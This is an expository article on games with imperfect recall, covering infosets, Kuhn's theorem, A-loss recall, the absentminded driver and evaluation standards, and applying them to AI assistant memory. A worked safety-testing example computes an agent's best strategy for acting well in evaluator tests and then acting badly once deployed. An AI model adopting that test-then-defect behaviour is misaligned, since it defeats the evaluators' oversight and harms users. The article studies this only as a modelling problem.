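# Imperfect recall in games: how forgetful players are solved and exploited, and whether an AI system should forget its users

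## What it means for a player to forget

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall when it no longer knows something that it knew earlier in the same game. It may have forgotten its last move, a card it saw, or whether it has already faced its current choice. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and most game theorists since then have assumed that players forget nothing. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, give two reasons for this assumption. Games with imperfect recall may have no equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Perfect recall also makes random play much simpler to describe. Computer scientists have recently returned to imperfect recall because engineers can deliberately build software that forgets, and often have good reason to.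 The designer of an AI assistant, for instance, decides what the assistant keeps about its users, and some of them will adapt their behaviour to that decision.

### Trees, information sets and strategies

A game that unfolds over time is usually described as a tree. Play starts at the root and moves from node to node until it reaches a leaf, which gives a payoff for every player. Each branching node belongs either to a player, who picks an action there, or to chance, in which case an action is drawn at random with fixed probabilities, as when a dealer turns up a card. Only one path leads to each node, so a node represents the complete history of the game up to that point.

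Players rarely know the complete history, so theorists group a player's decision nodes into information sets, or infosets. The player cannot tell the nodes in an infoset apart when it must choose. A poker player holding two kings, for example, faces one infoset with a separate node for every hand the opponent might hold. All the nodes in an infoset must offer the same actions, since the player could otherwise tell them apart by their actions. The player does know the game tree, including the payoffs and the chance probabilities.

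A pure strategy fixes one action for every infoset. *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, a textbook chapter by Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), defines two ways for a player to randomise. In a mixed strategy, the player randomly draws a complete plan for all infosets before play. In a behavioural strategy, the player makes an independent random choice at each infoset. The difference can change what a forgetful player is able to do, but it doesn't matter for a player with a perfect memory.

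### Perfect recall and three ways of losing it

Take any node and list, in order, the player's own infosets on the way there and the action it took at each. Osborne and Rubinstein treat this list as the record of the player's experience. Writing X(h) for the record at node h, a player has perfect recall if

X(h) = X(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same infoset.

A player with perfect recall can rebuild its whole record from its current infoset alone. If any infoset contains two nodes with different records, the player has imperfect recall.

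This definition separates forgetting from never having known. The record contains only the player's own infosets and actions, so it does not include another player's hidden move. The poker player with two kings does not know the opponent's hand, but its record is the same at every node of the infoset, so its recall is perfect. If in a later round the player cannot tell whether it raised or called in the first, its current infoset contains nodes with different records, and it has forgotten something.

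Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate three forms of forgetting with a small one-player tree for each:

- The player forgets its own action. It knows that it has already made a choice, but not which one.
- The player forgets an earlier observation. It sees the result of a chance move and acts on it, and at a later infoset it no longer has that result.
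- The player forgets whether it has been here before. Two nodes on a single path belong to the same infoset, so the player can pass through that infoset more than once in a single play. This form is called absentmindedness, and the usual example is a driver who cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports a matching result by the economist Klaus Ritzberger. Perfect recall is equivalent to the combination of three independent conditions: the player never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for it. Absentmindedness violates the third condition. Giving players a clock is enough to rule it out. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) does this by assuming that all players know how many actions have taken place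 whenever they move, though they can still forget which actions those were.

An infoset shows which nodes a player cannot tell apart, but not why. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object to the standard formalism because it merges what the rules show a player with what the player remembers. Two amateurs playing chess over a board without writing down their moves see every move, but know the earlier ones only if they memorised them. An online platform keeps the full log on the screen. A player with an excellent memory at the board and a player with a poor one on the platform may therefore have the same infosets. Piccione and Rubinstein add failure of inference as another cause. A driver may not recognise the 17th exit because he has lost count, or because he cannot infer its number even with a perfect mental picture of every junction. The cause does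 not affect the calculation of a good strategy, which depends only on how the nodes are grouped, but it matters to anyone who wants to change the grouping, for example by adding a log.

### The two-button example

A player presses one of two buttons, left or right, forgets which one it pressed, and presses again. It earns 1 if the two presses match and 0 if they differ. The player knows when it is making the second press, so there is no absentmindedness. The tree has a root, two nodes below it and four leaves. The two middle nodes form a single infoset, but their records differ because one contains a left press and the other a right press.

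Suppose the player tosses a coin before the game and commits to left-left on heads and right-right on tails. This is a mixed strategy, and the two presses always match. To find a behavioural strategy with the same results, let p be the probability of pressing left the first time and q the probability of pressing left the second time. Because the two presses are independent, p and q determine the probabilities of the four outcomes.

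| Strategy | Left-left | Left-right | Right-left | Right-right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: one coin toss before play | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Behavioural, in general | pq | p(1−q) | (1−p)q | (1−p)(1−q) | pq + (1−p)(1−q) |
| Behavioural, p = q = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To copy the mixed strategy, the player must never play left-right, which requires p = 0 or q = 1. But if p = 0 the player never plays left-left, and if q = 1 the player never plays right-right. So no values of p and q produce left-left half the time and right-right the other half, as Osborne and Rubinstein show with this tree. A player who presses each button half the time, independently, earns only 1/2.

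The mixed strategy succeeds because it reintroduces memory. At the second press, the player has forgotten its first press but must still remember how the coin fell. For this reason, Ayres (1998), in *Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection*, sets aside mixed strategies that have no behavioural equivalent. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) likewise treats behavioural strategies as the standard choice, and in work on imperfect recall, "strategy" alone usually means a behavioural strategy.

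Forgetting need not lower this player's payoff, however. It can decide in advance to press left both times, which earns 1. At the second press it does not remember the first, but it knows its plan, which is enough. Piccione and Rubinstein explain more generally that a single player's mixed strategy can never beat the best pure strategy, because it earns an average of what the pure strategies in it earn. Without absentmindedness, a behavioural strategy cannot beat the best pure strategy either, a result they credit to the mathematician John Isbell in 1957.

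An absentminded player can sometimes do better with a behavioural strategy than with any mixed strategy. Suppose the player in the button game cannot tell the first press from the second, and earns 1 if the two presses differ and 0 otherwise. The only pure strategies are "always left" and "always right". Both earn 0, and so does any mixed strategy, which chooses between them once before play. A behavioural strategy that presses left with probability p each time earns 2p(1−p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2.

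### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved in 1953 that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, meaning one that leads to each node of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper point out that well-known textbooks usually prove only that perfect recall guarantees this equivalence. The converse implies that whenever recall fails, there is at least one mixed strategy that a forgetful player cannot reproduce with a behavioural strategy.

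The proof of the textbook half, which converts a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, also shows why the conversion fails in the button game. It sets the probability of action a at an infoset to the probability that the randomly drawn plan chooses a there, given that the plan allows play to reach that infoset. At a node h, this is π(h, a)/π(h), where π(h) is the total probability of the plans compatible with reaching h, and π(h, a) is the probability of those that also take action a there. Under perfect recall, every node in the infoset requires the same earlier actions from the player, so the fraction is the same at every node. In the button game, a behavioural strategy needs a single probability for a second left press, but the coin-toss strategy gives 1 at the node after a left press and 0 at the node after a right press.

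### Maxmin value and exploitability

The loss affects the player's payoff once there is an opponent. Suppose a second person names a button without seeing either press, and pays the player 1 if both presses match it and nothing otherwise. Osborne and Rubinstein set this game as an exercise. If the player presses left with probability p the first time and, independently, q the second time, the player wins with probability pq when the opponent names left and (1−p)(1−q) when the opponent names right. The product of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4, which the player achieves by setting p = q = 1/2. With a mixed strategy, choosing left-left or right-right by a single coin toss, the player would win half the time whichever button the opponent named.

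The maxmin value is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Each strategy guarantees the player its payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply, and the maxmin value is the highest of these guaranteed payoffs. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) defines it over behavioural strategies, which makes the forgetful player's maxmin value 1/4 in this game.

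Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is how much more a best-responding opponent gets against the strategy than against the best available one. A forgetful player who always presses left wins nothing from an opponent who always names right, so the strategy's exploitability is 1/4. Pressing at random each time has an exploitability of 0.

Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, gives the traditional definition of exploitability for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss: the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. With perfect recall, that value exists because the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold it to. In the button game with behavioural strategies, these two numbers differ.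 The forgetful player can guarantee only 1/4, but the opponent cannot hold it below 1/2, because a player who knew which button the opponent names more often could press that button twice. The maxmin value, which is the most a player can guarantee, is therefore the safer benchmark for a forgetful player. But a forgetful strategy with an exploitability of 0 can still guarantee less than a strategy that uses memory. In the button game, a player who remembered its first press could choose a button at random, press it twice, and guarantee 1/2, twice what the best forgetful strategy guarantees.

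### Why model a machine as forgetful

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which software forgets because of how people build or use it. These cases answer the objection that perfect recall is the natural assumption for software because a computer can store nearly everything it encounters. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a later paper from an overlapping group, adds that forgetting by design follows predictable rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting.

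One case is a team whose members share a goal but cannot talk during play. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how theorists treat such a team as a single player who "forgets" what one member saw as soon as another member has to act, even though no member has lost any memory. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell interpreted the player similarly in 1957, as an organisation whose many agents act at different moments on instructions issued beforehand.

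Copies of one program are in a similar position. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that runs separately on many people's phones for a day and reports back afterwards. If every copy follows the same pure strategy, all users see the same content and the operator learns very little, so the copies should randomise. A similar problem arises in safety testing, when an evaluator runs an AI agent in simulation before releasing it. The evaluator needs the agent to be unable to tell the test from the real world, so the agent must not remember whether it has already acted in a simulation.

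Privacy is a reason to delete information that a system actually had. The 2026 paper gives the example of a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors. People may refuse to disclose their HIV status or medical history unless the system erases what it learned about everyone it turned down. Schlegel and Sun argue that software, unlike a person, can make a credible promise to forget if the language model runs inside protected hardware that enforces the deletion and lets outsiders check which code is running. They acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware.

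Finally, some games are too large to solve in full, so analysts solve an abstraction, a smaller game that merges situations from the original. In poker, they have often merged situations that differ only in details of the past. The abstraction then has imperfect recall, even though the original game has perfect recall.

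## Writing down a forgetful player's game

Before anyone can solve a game with imperfect recall, someone has to write it down. The usual method starts with a player that remembers everything and then takes information away:

1. Draw the full-memory tree, with its chance moves, other players and payoffs. At this stage, an infoset contains several nodes only if the player never had the information to separate them.
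2. List what the player loses, and at what point in the game.
3. Merge the infosets that the player can no longer tell apart.
4. Check that all nodes in a merged infoset offer the same actions.

For example, in a safety test adapted from the 2026 benchmark paper by Tewolde and colleagues, an evaluator can test an AI agent up to twice before deploying it, in a simulation that looks exactly like the real world. At each opportunity to test, the evaluator runs the test with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent immediately. In each test, the agent acts well or badly. If it acts badly, the game ends and it earns 0. Once deployed, it acts one last time and earns 10 for acting badly or 1 for acting well.

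The agent has five decision nodes: two tests, and deployment after zero, one or two tests. An agent with full memory can't directly observe whether it is in a test, but it knows how many times it has acted. It therefore has three infosets, for zero, one and two earlier actions. The last contains a single node, because an agent that has acted twice must have been through both tests. If the evaluator erases the agent's memory after every action, the agent loses its count and all five nodes merge into one infoset. This is absentmindedness, because a single play can pass through that infoset three times. The fourth step matters here too, because if the deployed agent had a payment tool that was missing from the simulation, it could tell deployment from a test, and the merge would be wrong.

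Schlegel and Sun give rules for the merging step. They imagine a pill that a player can take during a full-memory game to forget chosen events. The pill can merge infosets but never split them. For simplicity, they also assume that whatever the player forgets stays forgotten. This assumption may fail for software, which can delete a conversation from its working memory and later read it back from a log. The modeller then has to separate the merged nodes again from the moment of reading. In their model, the other players also see that the player has taken the pill. In general, merging one player's infosets doesn't change its opponents' infosets, so the modeller must decide separately whether the opponents know about the forgetting.

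### From a tree to a polynomial

Under a behavioural strategy, the probability of reaching an ending is the product of the probabilities along its path, so the player's expected payoff is

U = Σ u(z) · c(z) · s(z), summed over all endings z.

Here u(z) is the payoff at ending z, and c(z) and s(z) are the products of the chance probabilities and the player's own action probabilities on the path to z. An infoset with two actions needs one variable, x for the first action and 1 − x for the second. An infoset with more actions needs one variable per action, and these must add up to 1. The result is a polynomial in these variables. If there are other players, the products also include their action probabilities, and each player has a separate polynomial. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) uses this form for games with several forgetful players.

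In the testing example, let a, b and c be the probabilities that an agent with full memory acts well after zero, one and two earlier actions. Once deployed, an agent that acts well with probability a earns a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 9a on average. Its overall expected payoff is

U = (1/5)(10 − 9a) + (4/25)a(10 − 9b) + (16/25)ab(10 − 9c).

The best strategy is to act well twice and then badly, which earns 6.76. Merging the three infosets forces the three probabilities to be equal. With a = b = c = x, the expected payoff becomes

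U = (10 − 9x)(5 + 4x + 16x²)/25.

The forgetful agent does best by acting well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43. It would earn 2 by always acting badly and 1 by always acting well.

The highest power of x is 3 because play can pass through the infoset three times. Tewolde and colleagues noted in 2023 that, more generally, the degree of the polynomial is at most the largest number of decisions the player makes on any path. Without absentmindedness, no path visits an infoset twice, so no variable is squared.

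Perfect recall also leaves a mark on the polynomial. In the full-memory version above, b appears only in terms that contain a, and c only in terms that contain both a and b. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* turns this pattern into a test for games with two actions per infoset. A polynomial belongs to a perfect-recall game if, for some variable x, it can take the form

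x·f + (1 − x)·g + h,

where f, g and h have no variables in common, do not contain x, and each pass the same test in turn. The two-button game fails. Its polynomial is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and no way of rewriting it keeps q in only one of the three parts.

### From a polynomial to a game

The correspondence also works in reverse. For any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1, one can build a one-player game whose expected payoff is that polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) illustrate the construction with 2x²y − 3xyz.

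Each variable becomes an infoset with two actions, left and right, and the variable's value is the probability of going left. A chance move at the root picks one of the polynomial's terms uniformly at random. The player then meets one decision node for each occurrence of a variable in that term. Going right at any of these nodes ends the game with a payoff of 0. Going left at all of them gives a payoff equal to the term's coefficient times the number of terms, which cancels the probability of the chance move.

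| Term | Chance probability | Infosets visited | Payoff for going left every time | Contribution to expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x²y | 1/2 | x, x, y | 4 | 2x²y |
| −3xyz | 1/2 | x, y, z | −6 | −3xyz |

The x infoset contains three nodes, two of them on the same path, so the player is absentminded there. At y, the player does not know which term chance picked, or whether it has gone left once or twice. The z infoset contains only one node. The best strategy is to go left at x and y and right at z, which earns 2.

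A constant term becomes a branch that ends immediately. The number of decision nodes is the sum of the degrees of the terms, six in this case, so the game takes roughly as much space to write down as the polynomial. This is why hard problems about polynomials carry over to forgetful players. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues also gave a version of the construction in which a wrong action does not end the branch. The tree can then become exponentially larger, but the player's strategy no longer affects how often it visits each infoset, which is useful in some proofs.

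Several games can have the same polynomial, because it depends on what each strategy earns and not on the order of the decisions. In the first branch above, the player could meet y before the two x nodes, and every strategy would still earn the same.

### A-loss recall

A-loss recall is a kind of forgetting that is easier to handle than some others. The player may forget which action it took at an earlier infoset, but it never forgets anything it learned from chance or from other players. Formally, for every two nodes in the same infoset, the player's records of past infosets and actions are either identical or first differ in the action it took at some shared earlier infoset. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) traces this class of games to the economists Mamoru Kaneko and J. Jude Kline, who wrote about it in 1995.

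The two-button player has A-loss recall, because it forgets only which button it pressed. A poker player who forgets one of its cards does not have A-loss recall, because its records first differ in what it saw, before it took any action.

A-loss recall makes it easy to compute a best response to an opponent whose strategy is known. Splitting each infoset into the largest possible groups of nodes with identical records undoes the merging and produces the coarsest perfect-recall refinement of the game. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that this refinement restores only the information that perfect recall requires.

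*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) explains why an A-loss player can use a plan computed for the refined game. If two groups were split from the same infoset, the player must take different actions at some earlier infoset to reach them. A pure plan fixes that earlier action, so it can reach only one of the two groups. At the original infoset, the player takes the action the plan prescribes for the group it can reach. The forgetful player therefore has the same pure plans as a player with perfect recall. One of those plans is a best response, and standard methods for perfect-recall games find it quickly.

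This argument fails if the player forgets something that chance revealed. The same pure strategy may then reach both groups, depending on the chance move, and the player has to take the same action in both. In an example from Čermák and colleagues, a player who chooses the best action at each infoset separately earns 2, while a different plan would earn almost 2.5. With A-loss recall, a best response is easy to find, but finding the strategy with the best guarantee against an unknown opponent is still hard.

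### Converting other games to A-loss recall

*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) uses the fact that a polynomial does not record the order of decisions. In one example, teammates Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after the roll of a three-sided die numbered 0 to 2. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd roll. Alice knows only whether the roll was a 2, and Bob knows neither the roll nor Alice's choice. Treated as a single player, the team has forgotten what Alice saw by the time Bob chooses, so it does not have A-loss recall.

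But Bob's choice depends on nothing that happens before it, so the modeller can move it to the start of the game. The team now makes Bob's choice, forgets it, learns what Alice learns about the die, and makes Alice's choice. It forgets only its own action, so it has A-loss recall. The move only changes the order in which the probabilities along each path are multiplied, so the polynomial stays the same. The tree also stays the same size. Gimbert and colleagues' algorithm finds such an order by looking for an infoset that every path visits, moving it to the front, and repeating the search in what remains. It can treat paths with no infosets in common separately. Its running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

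Reordering does not always work. It fails, for example, if Bob sees Alice's coin but not the die. A more general conversion adds decisions that make no difference to the payoff. Suppose a path has the product xy and never visits the infoset z. Since

xy = xyz + xy(1 − z),

the modeller can replace its ending with two endings, one for each action at z. Repeating this for every missing infoset produces a tree in which all paths visit all infosets in the same order. The player forgets its earlier actions but nothing else, and suitable payoffs make the new polynomial equal to the old one. A strategy for the new game can then be used in the original, with the same probabilities at each infoset.

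Every game without absentmindedness can be converted in this way, but the resulting tree may be enormous. With 30 infosets of two actions each, the full construction has more than a billion endings. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest such conversion. For the version in which Bob sees Alice's coin, its size grows only quadratically. They also construct games with about n² endings for which even the smallest conversion has on the order of 2ⁿ endings. The method cannot convert absentminded games, because a game with A-loss recall cannot produce a squared variable.

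### An AI assistant's memory as infosets

For an assistant built on a language model, a practical rule is that two nodes belong in the same infoset if the model has identical input and the same available actions at both. The input is everything the model can read when it chooses its reply, namely its instructions, the visible conversation, and any stored notes or search results.

A context window is the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When a conversation exceeds this limit, many systems drop the oldest turns, and the model can no longer distinguish histories that differ only in those turns. If the lost turns contained user messages or search results, the assistant has usually forgotten observations, so it does not have A-loss recall. A system that kept every user message and deleted only the assistant's own replies would have A-loss recall. Dropping turns can also cause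 absentmindedness if the visible text is the same at two points in one conversation. A turn counter that always stays visible prevents this.

When an assistant's memory resets between sessions, how its forgetting is modelled depends on where the game begins and ends. Suppose the game covers all of one user's conversations with the assistant, and the user opens two of them with the same message. If the assistant sees no date or session number, both openings belong to the same infoset, and the assistant is absentminded. A visible date separates the openings, but the assistant still forgets what it observed and did in the first session. If the modeller instead treats each session as a separate game, there is no forgetting between sessions. That model is simpler, but it cannot represent a user who behaves well in one session to gain something in the next. Persistent memory separates some of the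 histories that a reset would merge. A stored note that the user has asked for a refund distinguishes that user from one with no note, but all the histories that would have produced the same note remain merged.

Parallel copies of an assistant act as one player in the model. The tree places their decisions one after another, in any order, because no copy sees what the others do. If the copies receive identical inputs, all their nodes are in one infoset, so the player is absentminded even though each copy acts only once and forgets nothing. Suppose that exactly one of three identical copies should send a reminder, and each sends it with probability x. They succeed with probability 3x(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 4/9. If the copies were numbered, the first could always send the reminder and the others could never send it. When copies receive different inputs, the combined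 player forgets observations, as with Alice and Bob, although reordering the decisions may give it A-loss recall.

### Common modelling errors

A common mistake is to let the player randomise jointly across infosets, which restores its memory, as the coin toss did in the two-button game. In code, this happens when a program draws a random plan at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. If the real system shares a random number between sessions or copies, the tree should include it as a chance move whose result the player sees at every infoset. Otherwise, each decision needs its own independent draw.

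A related mistake is to give an absentminded player a separate variable for each visit to the same infoset. In the testing example, this would credit the forgetful agent with 6.76 instead of 2.43. It would also imply that the agent behaves well in both tests and badly afterwards, which the agent cannot plan to do without keeping count.

Modellers can also merge too many situations into one infoset. An agent that has lost its conversation history may still be able to work out what it did from files it edited earlier. The infosets should therefore reflect everything the agent can read, including traces the designer didn't think of as memory. The opposite problem arises when a fact is still in the visible text but the model fails to use it, because the rule of identical text then describes a player with a better memory than the real system has.

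## Choosing a standard of good play

For a player with perfect recall, the analyst can judge a strategy before or during play and reach the same conclusion. A plan that is best before the game starts is still best at every infoset the player reaches, and a strategy the player never wants to revise during play was the best plan from the start. Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that both claims can fail for a forgetful player. The analyst then has to choose between several standards of good play, and the best strategy for a game can depend on that choice.

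### The absentminded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second motorway exit takes him home and is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Both decision nodes therefore belong to a single infoset.

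If the driver cannot randomise, he can only plan to exit every time, which earns 0, or to continue every time, which earns 1. If he can, let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each exit earns 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which earns 4/3.

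When he reaches a junction, he has learned nothing new, because he knew he would reach one, and he wants the same things as before. Yet he seems to have a reason to change his plan. If he cannot randomise and has planned to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now is worth 2 on average, which is better than the motel. But if he is a driver who leaves, he cannot have passed an exit already, so he must be at the first one, where leaving is worth 0. He should therefore continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same reason to change it.

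The driver who randomises has a similar problem. Under his plan, he reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two journeys out of three. He should therefore believe that he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If b is this belief, continuing with probability p from now on is worth

b(4p − 3p²) + (1 − b)(4 − 3p).

At b = 3/5, this expression is highest at p = 1/3 rather than the planned 2/3. The driver therefore calculates that he can raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8 by exiting with higher probability. But continuing with probability 1/3 from the start would give him an expected payoff of only 1, less than the 4/3 from the original plan.

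Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the player never wants to revise it in this way. The driver's only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19, less than the best plan earns.

When the driver calculates at the junction, he can change his present choice and any later one, but he holds fixed his belief about where he is, which depends on how he chose earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this as one possible way out of the paradox. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the state of the world does not depend on what the person does. "Being at the second exit" does depend on what the driver does, because he only gets there by continuing at the first.

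### Is there a paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and that any reasoning that persuades him at one exit will also persuade him at the other. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given, and check that his best action at the current exit agrees with it.

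Suppose he expects to continue with probability p at the other exit. He is then at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p). Exiting gives him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth 4p/(1 + p) on average. Continuing is worth 4 − 3p at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). If p is below 2/3, continuing is better and he would always continue. If p is above 2/3, he would always exit. The two actions are equally good, at 8/5 each, only when p = 2/3, which is the probability he chose in the bar. This is therefore the only value of p at which his choice at this exit can match what he expects to do at the other.

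The driver is indifferent at this point, so he has no reason at the junction to choose exactly 2/3. He gets the number from his plan, and the calculation only confirms that he can't gain by departing from it. Aumann and colleagues accept this because they think an absentminded driver can coordinate his two decisions only before he sets out.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer these and other critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They find the assumptions of Aumann and colleagues plausible, but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the game. Their critics had written that a driver could control what he does at a later exit only by some "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would be just as mysterious for the driver to think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

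They also defend the version without randomisation, which Aumann and colleagues had considered less interesting. A driver may have no way to randomise, in which case no strategy passes the test at the junction. If he expects to continue at the other exit, he prefers to exit here, and if he expects to exit there, he prefers to continue here.

Other critics removed the paradox by changing the model. The economist Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to reach the motorway first. This gives the same answer of 2/3, but it also allows an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2 that the real driver cannot achieve. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, assumed that the driver reviews his plan only at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who infers his location from wanting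 to change the plan should infer nothing from wanting to keep it.

Piccione and Rubinstein end with a test for software. A program computes the driver's strategy at each junction, and he can either carry out the result or replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. The program passes if he never wants to replace it. A program that computes the best plan fails, because some replacements look better to him at the junction. Only the time-consistent strategy, exiting with probability 5/9, passes, and they add that it is easy to invent a different test which that strategy fails.

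### Three standards

The dispute is about which of the driver's decisions his present choice settles. In the original paradox, it settles the present decision and any later one, but not an earlier one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* works with two simpler assumptions, each named after a theory in philosophy. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what it is evidence for. If the driver exits here, that is evidence that he exits whenever he faces this choice, so a change applies at every visit. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it brings about. Exiting here has no effect on how he chooses at other visits, so a change applies once. Together with the plan made in advance, this gives three standards:

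- A strategy is an optimal plan if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff before the game starts.
- It is an EDT equilibrium if no infoset gains by changing its action, when the change applies at every visit to that infoset.
- It is a CDT equilibrium if no infoset gains by changing its action on one visit only, with all other visits unchanged.

In a game with several players, the first standard becomes a Nash equilibrium. The EDT and CDT conditions apply to each player with the opponents' strategies held fixed.

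The EDT condition compares the values of two ordinary strategies. The CDT condition needs a formula of its own, because a player who changes its action on one visit only is no longer following a behavioural strategy. Let σ be the current strategy and I an infoset. For each action a, define

D(a) = Σ P(h) · U(h, a), summed over all nodes h in I.

Here P(h) is the probability that play reaches h under σ, and U(h, a) is the expected payoff if the player takes a at h and follows σ afterwards. The value of switching to a randomised action ρ is then

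U(σ) + Σ [ρ(a) − σ(a)] · D(a), summed over all actions a at I.

The strategy is a CDT equilibrium if no ρ at any infoset makes this larger than U(σ). Because the formula is linear in ρ, checking the pure actions is enough.

For the driver who continues with probability 2/3, D(continue) = 1 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3 and D(exit) = 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. The two are equal, so changing that probability doesn't help him. Dividing either value by 5/3, the average number of exits he reaches, gives the 8/5 that Aumann and colleagues' driver calculates at the junction.

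D(a) is also the partial derivative of the player's polynomial with respect to the probability of a. If the driver raises that probability by a small amount ε at every visit, his payoff changes by ε times the sum of the effects at the separate visits, plus terms of order ε² for changing several visits at once. Under CDT, he counts only the first part. A CDT equilibrium is therefore a strategy that no small change can improve to first order. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in a one-player game, the CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the usual first-order test for a maximum under constraints.

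The formula is less reliable for large changes. If the driver plans always to continue, the formula gives switching to exiting a value of 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, although no behavioural strategy earns more than 4/3. The formula's value is too high because it adds up the gains from changing the action at each visit separately, and the driver cannot get all of those gains on one journey.

### How the standards differ

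Every optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first claim holds because an optimal plan is at least as good as every other strategy, including those that differ from it at a single infoset. For the second, suppose a strategy is not a CDT equilibrium. Then some change brings a first-order gain, so the player would also gain by shifting very slightly in that direction at every visit. The strategy is therefore not an EDT equilibrium.

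Neither statement holds in reverse. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a road with three identical exits, where only the third has any value. If it is worth 6 and the driver continues with probability c at each exit, he earns 6c²(1 − c). If he always exits, he earns nothing, and continuing just once would only take him to the second exit, where he would also earn nothing. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium. But it is not an EDT equilibrium, because continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit earns 8/9. Always continuing would also earn 0, so checking for an EDT equilibrium requires considering randomised changes too.

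An EDT equilibrium can in turn be much worse than the optimal plan. Suppose the payoffs of the two-button game are changed so that two left presses earn 1, two right presses earn 2, and a mismatch still earns 0. The optimal plan is to press right twice, but pressing left twice is an EDT equilibrium. At the first press, a player who expects to press left later does best to press left now, and at the second, a player who believes it pressed left earlier does best to press left again. The player would have to change its action at both infosets to do better, because changing only one produces a mismatch.

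If two right presses earn 1,000 instead of 2, pressing left twice is still an equilibrium and still earns 1. The loss from settling for an equilibrium therefore has no upper limit. A team can get stuck on a poor convention in the same way when each member does their best given what the others do.

This game has no absentmindedness, so the player makes each decision once and the EDT and CDT equilibria are the same. They can differ only when a player may visit an infoset more than once, as on the road with three exits. If a player has only one infoset, changing the choice at every visit changes the whole strategy, so every EDT equilibrium is an optimal plan. A player can thus fail to coordinate choices across different infosets in either kind of equilibrium, but across repeated visits to the same infoset only in a CDT equilibrium.

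A one-player game always has an optimal plan, but a game with opponents may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, even if only one player is forgetful. The weaker standards have the advantage that they can still be met in some of these games. An example is the earlier button game with an opponent who names a button. If both choose at random, the player earns 1/4 and cannot gain by changing one press alone, so this is both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because pressing left twice would earn 1/2. No other pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium either, because the player can earn at least 1/2 against any fixed strategy of the opponent, while the opponent can hold any fixed strategy of the player to 1/4 or less. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) proved in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that every finite game has a CDT equilibrium,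 whereas an EDT equilibrium may not exist in games with absentmindedness and several players. CDT equilibria are also generally easier to compute than the alternatives.

### Which visit is this?

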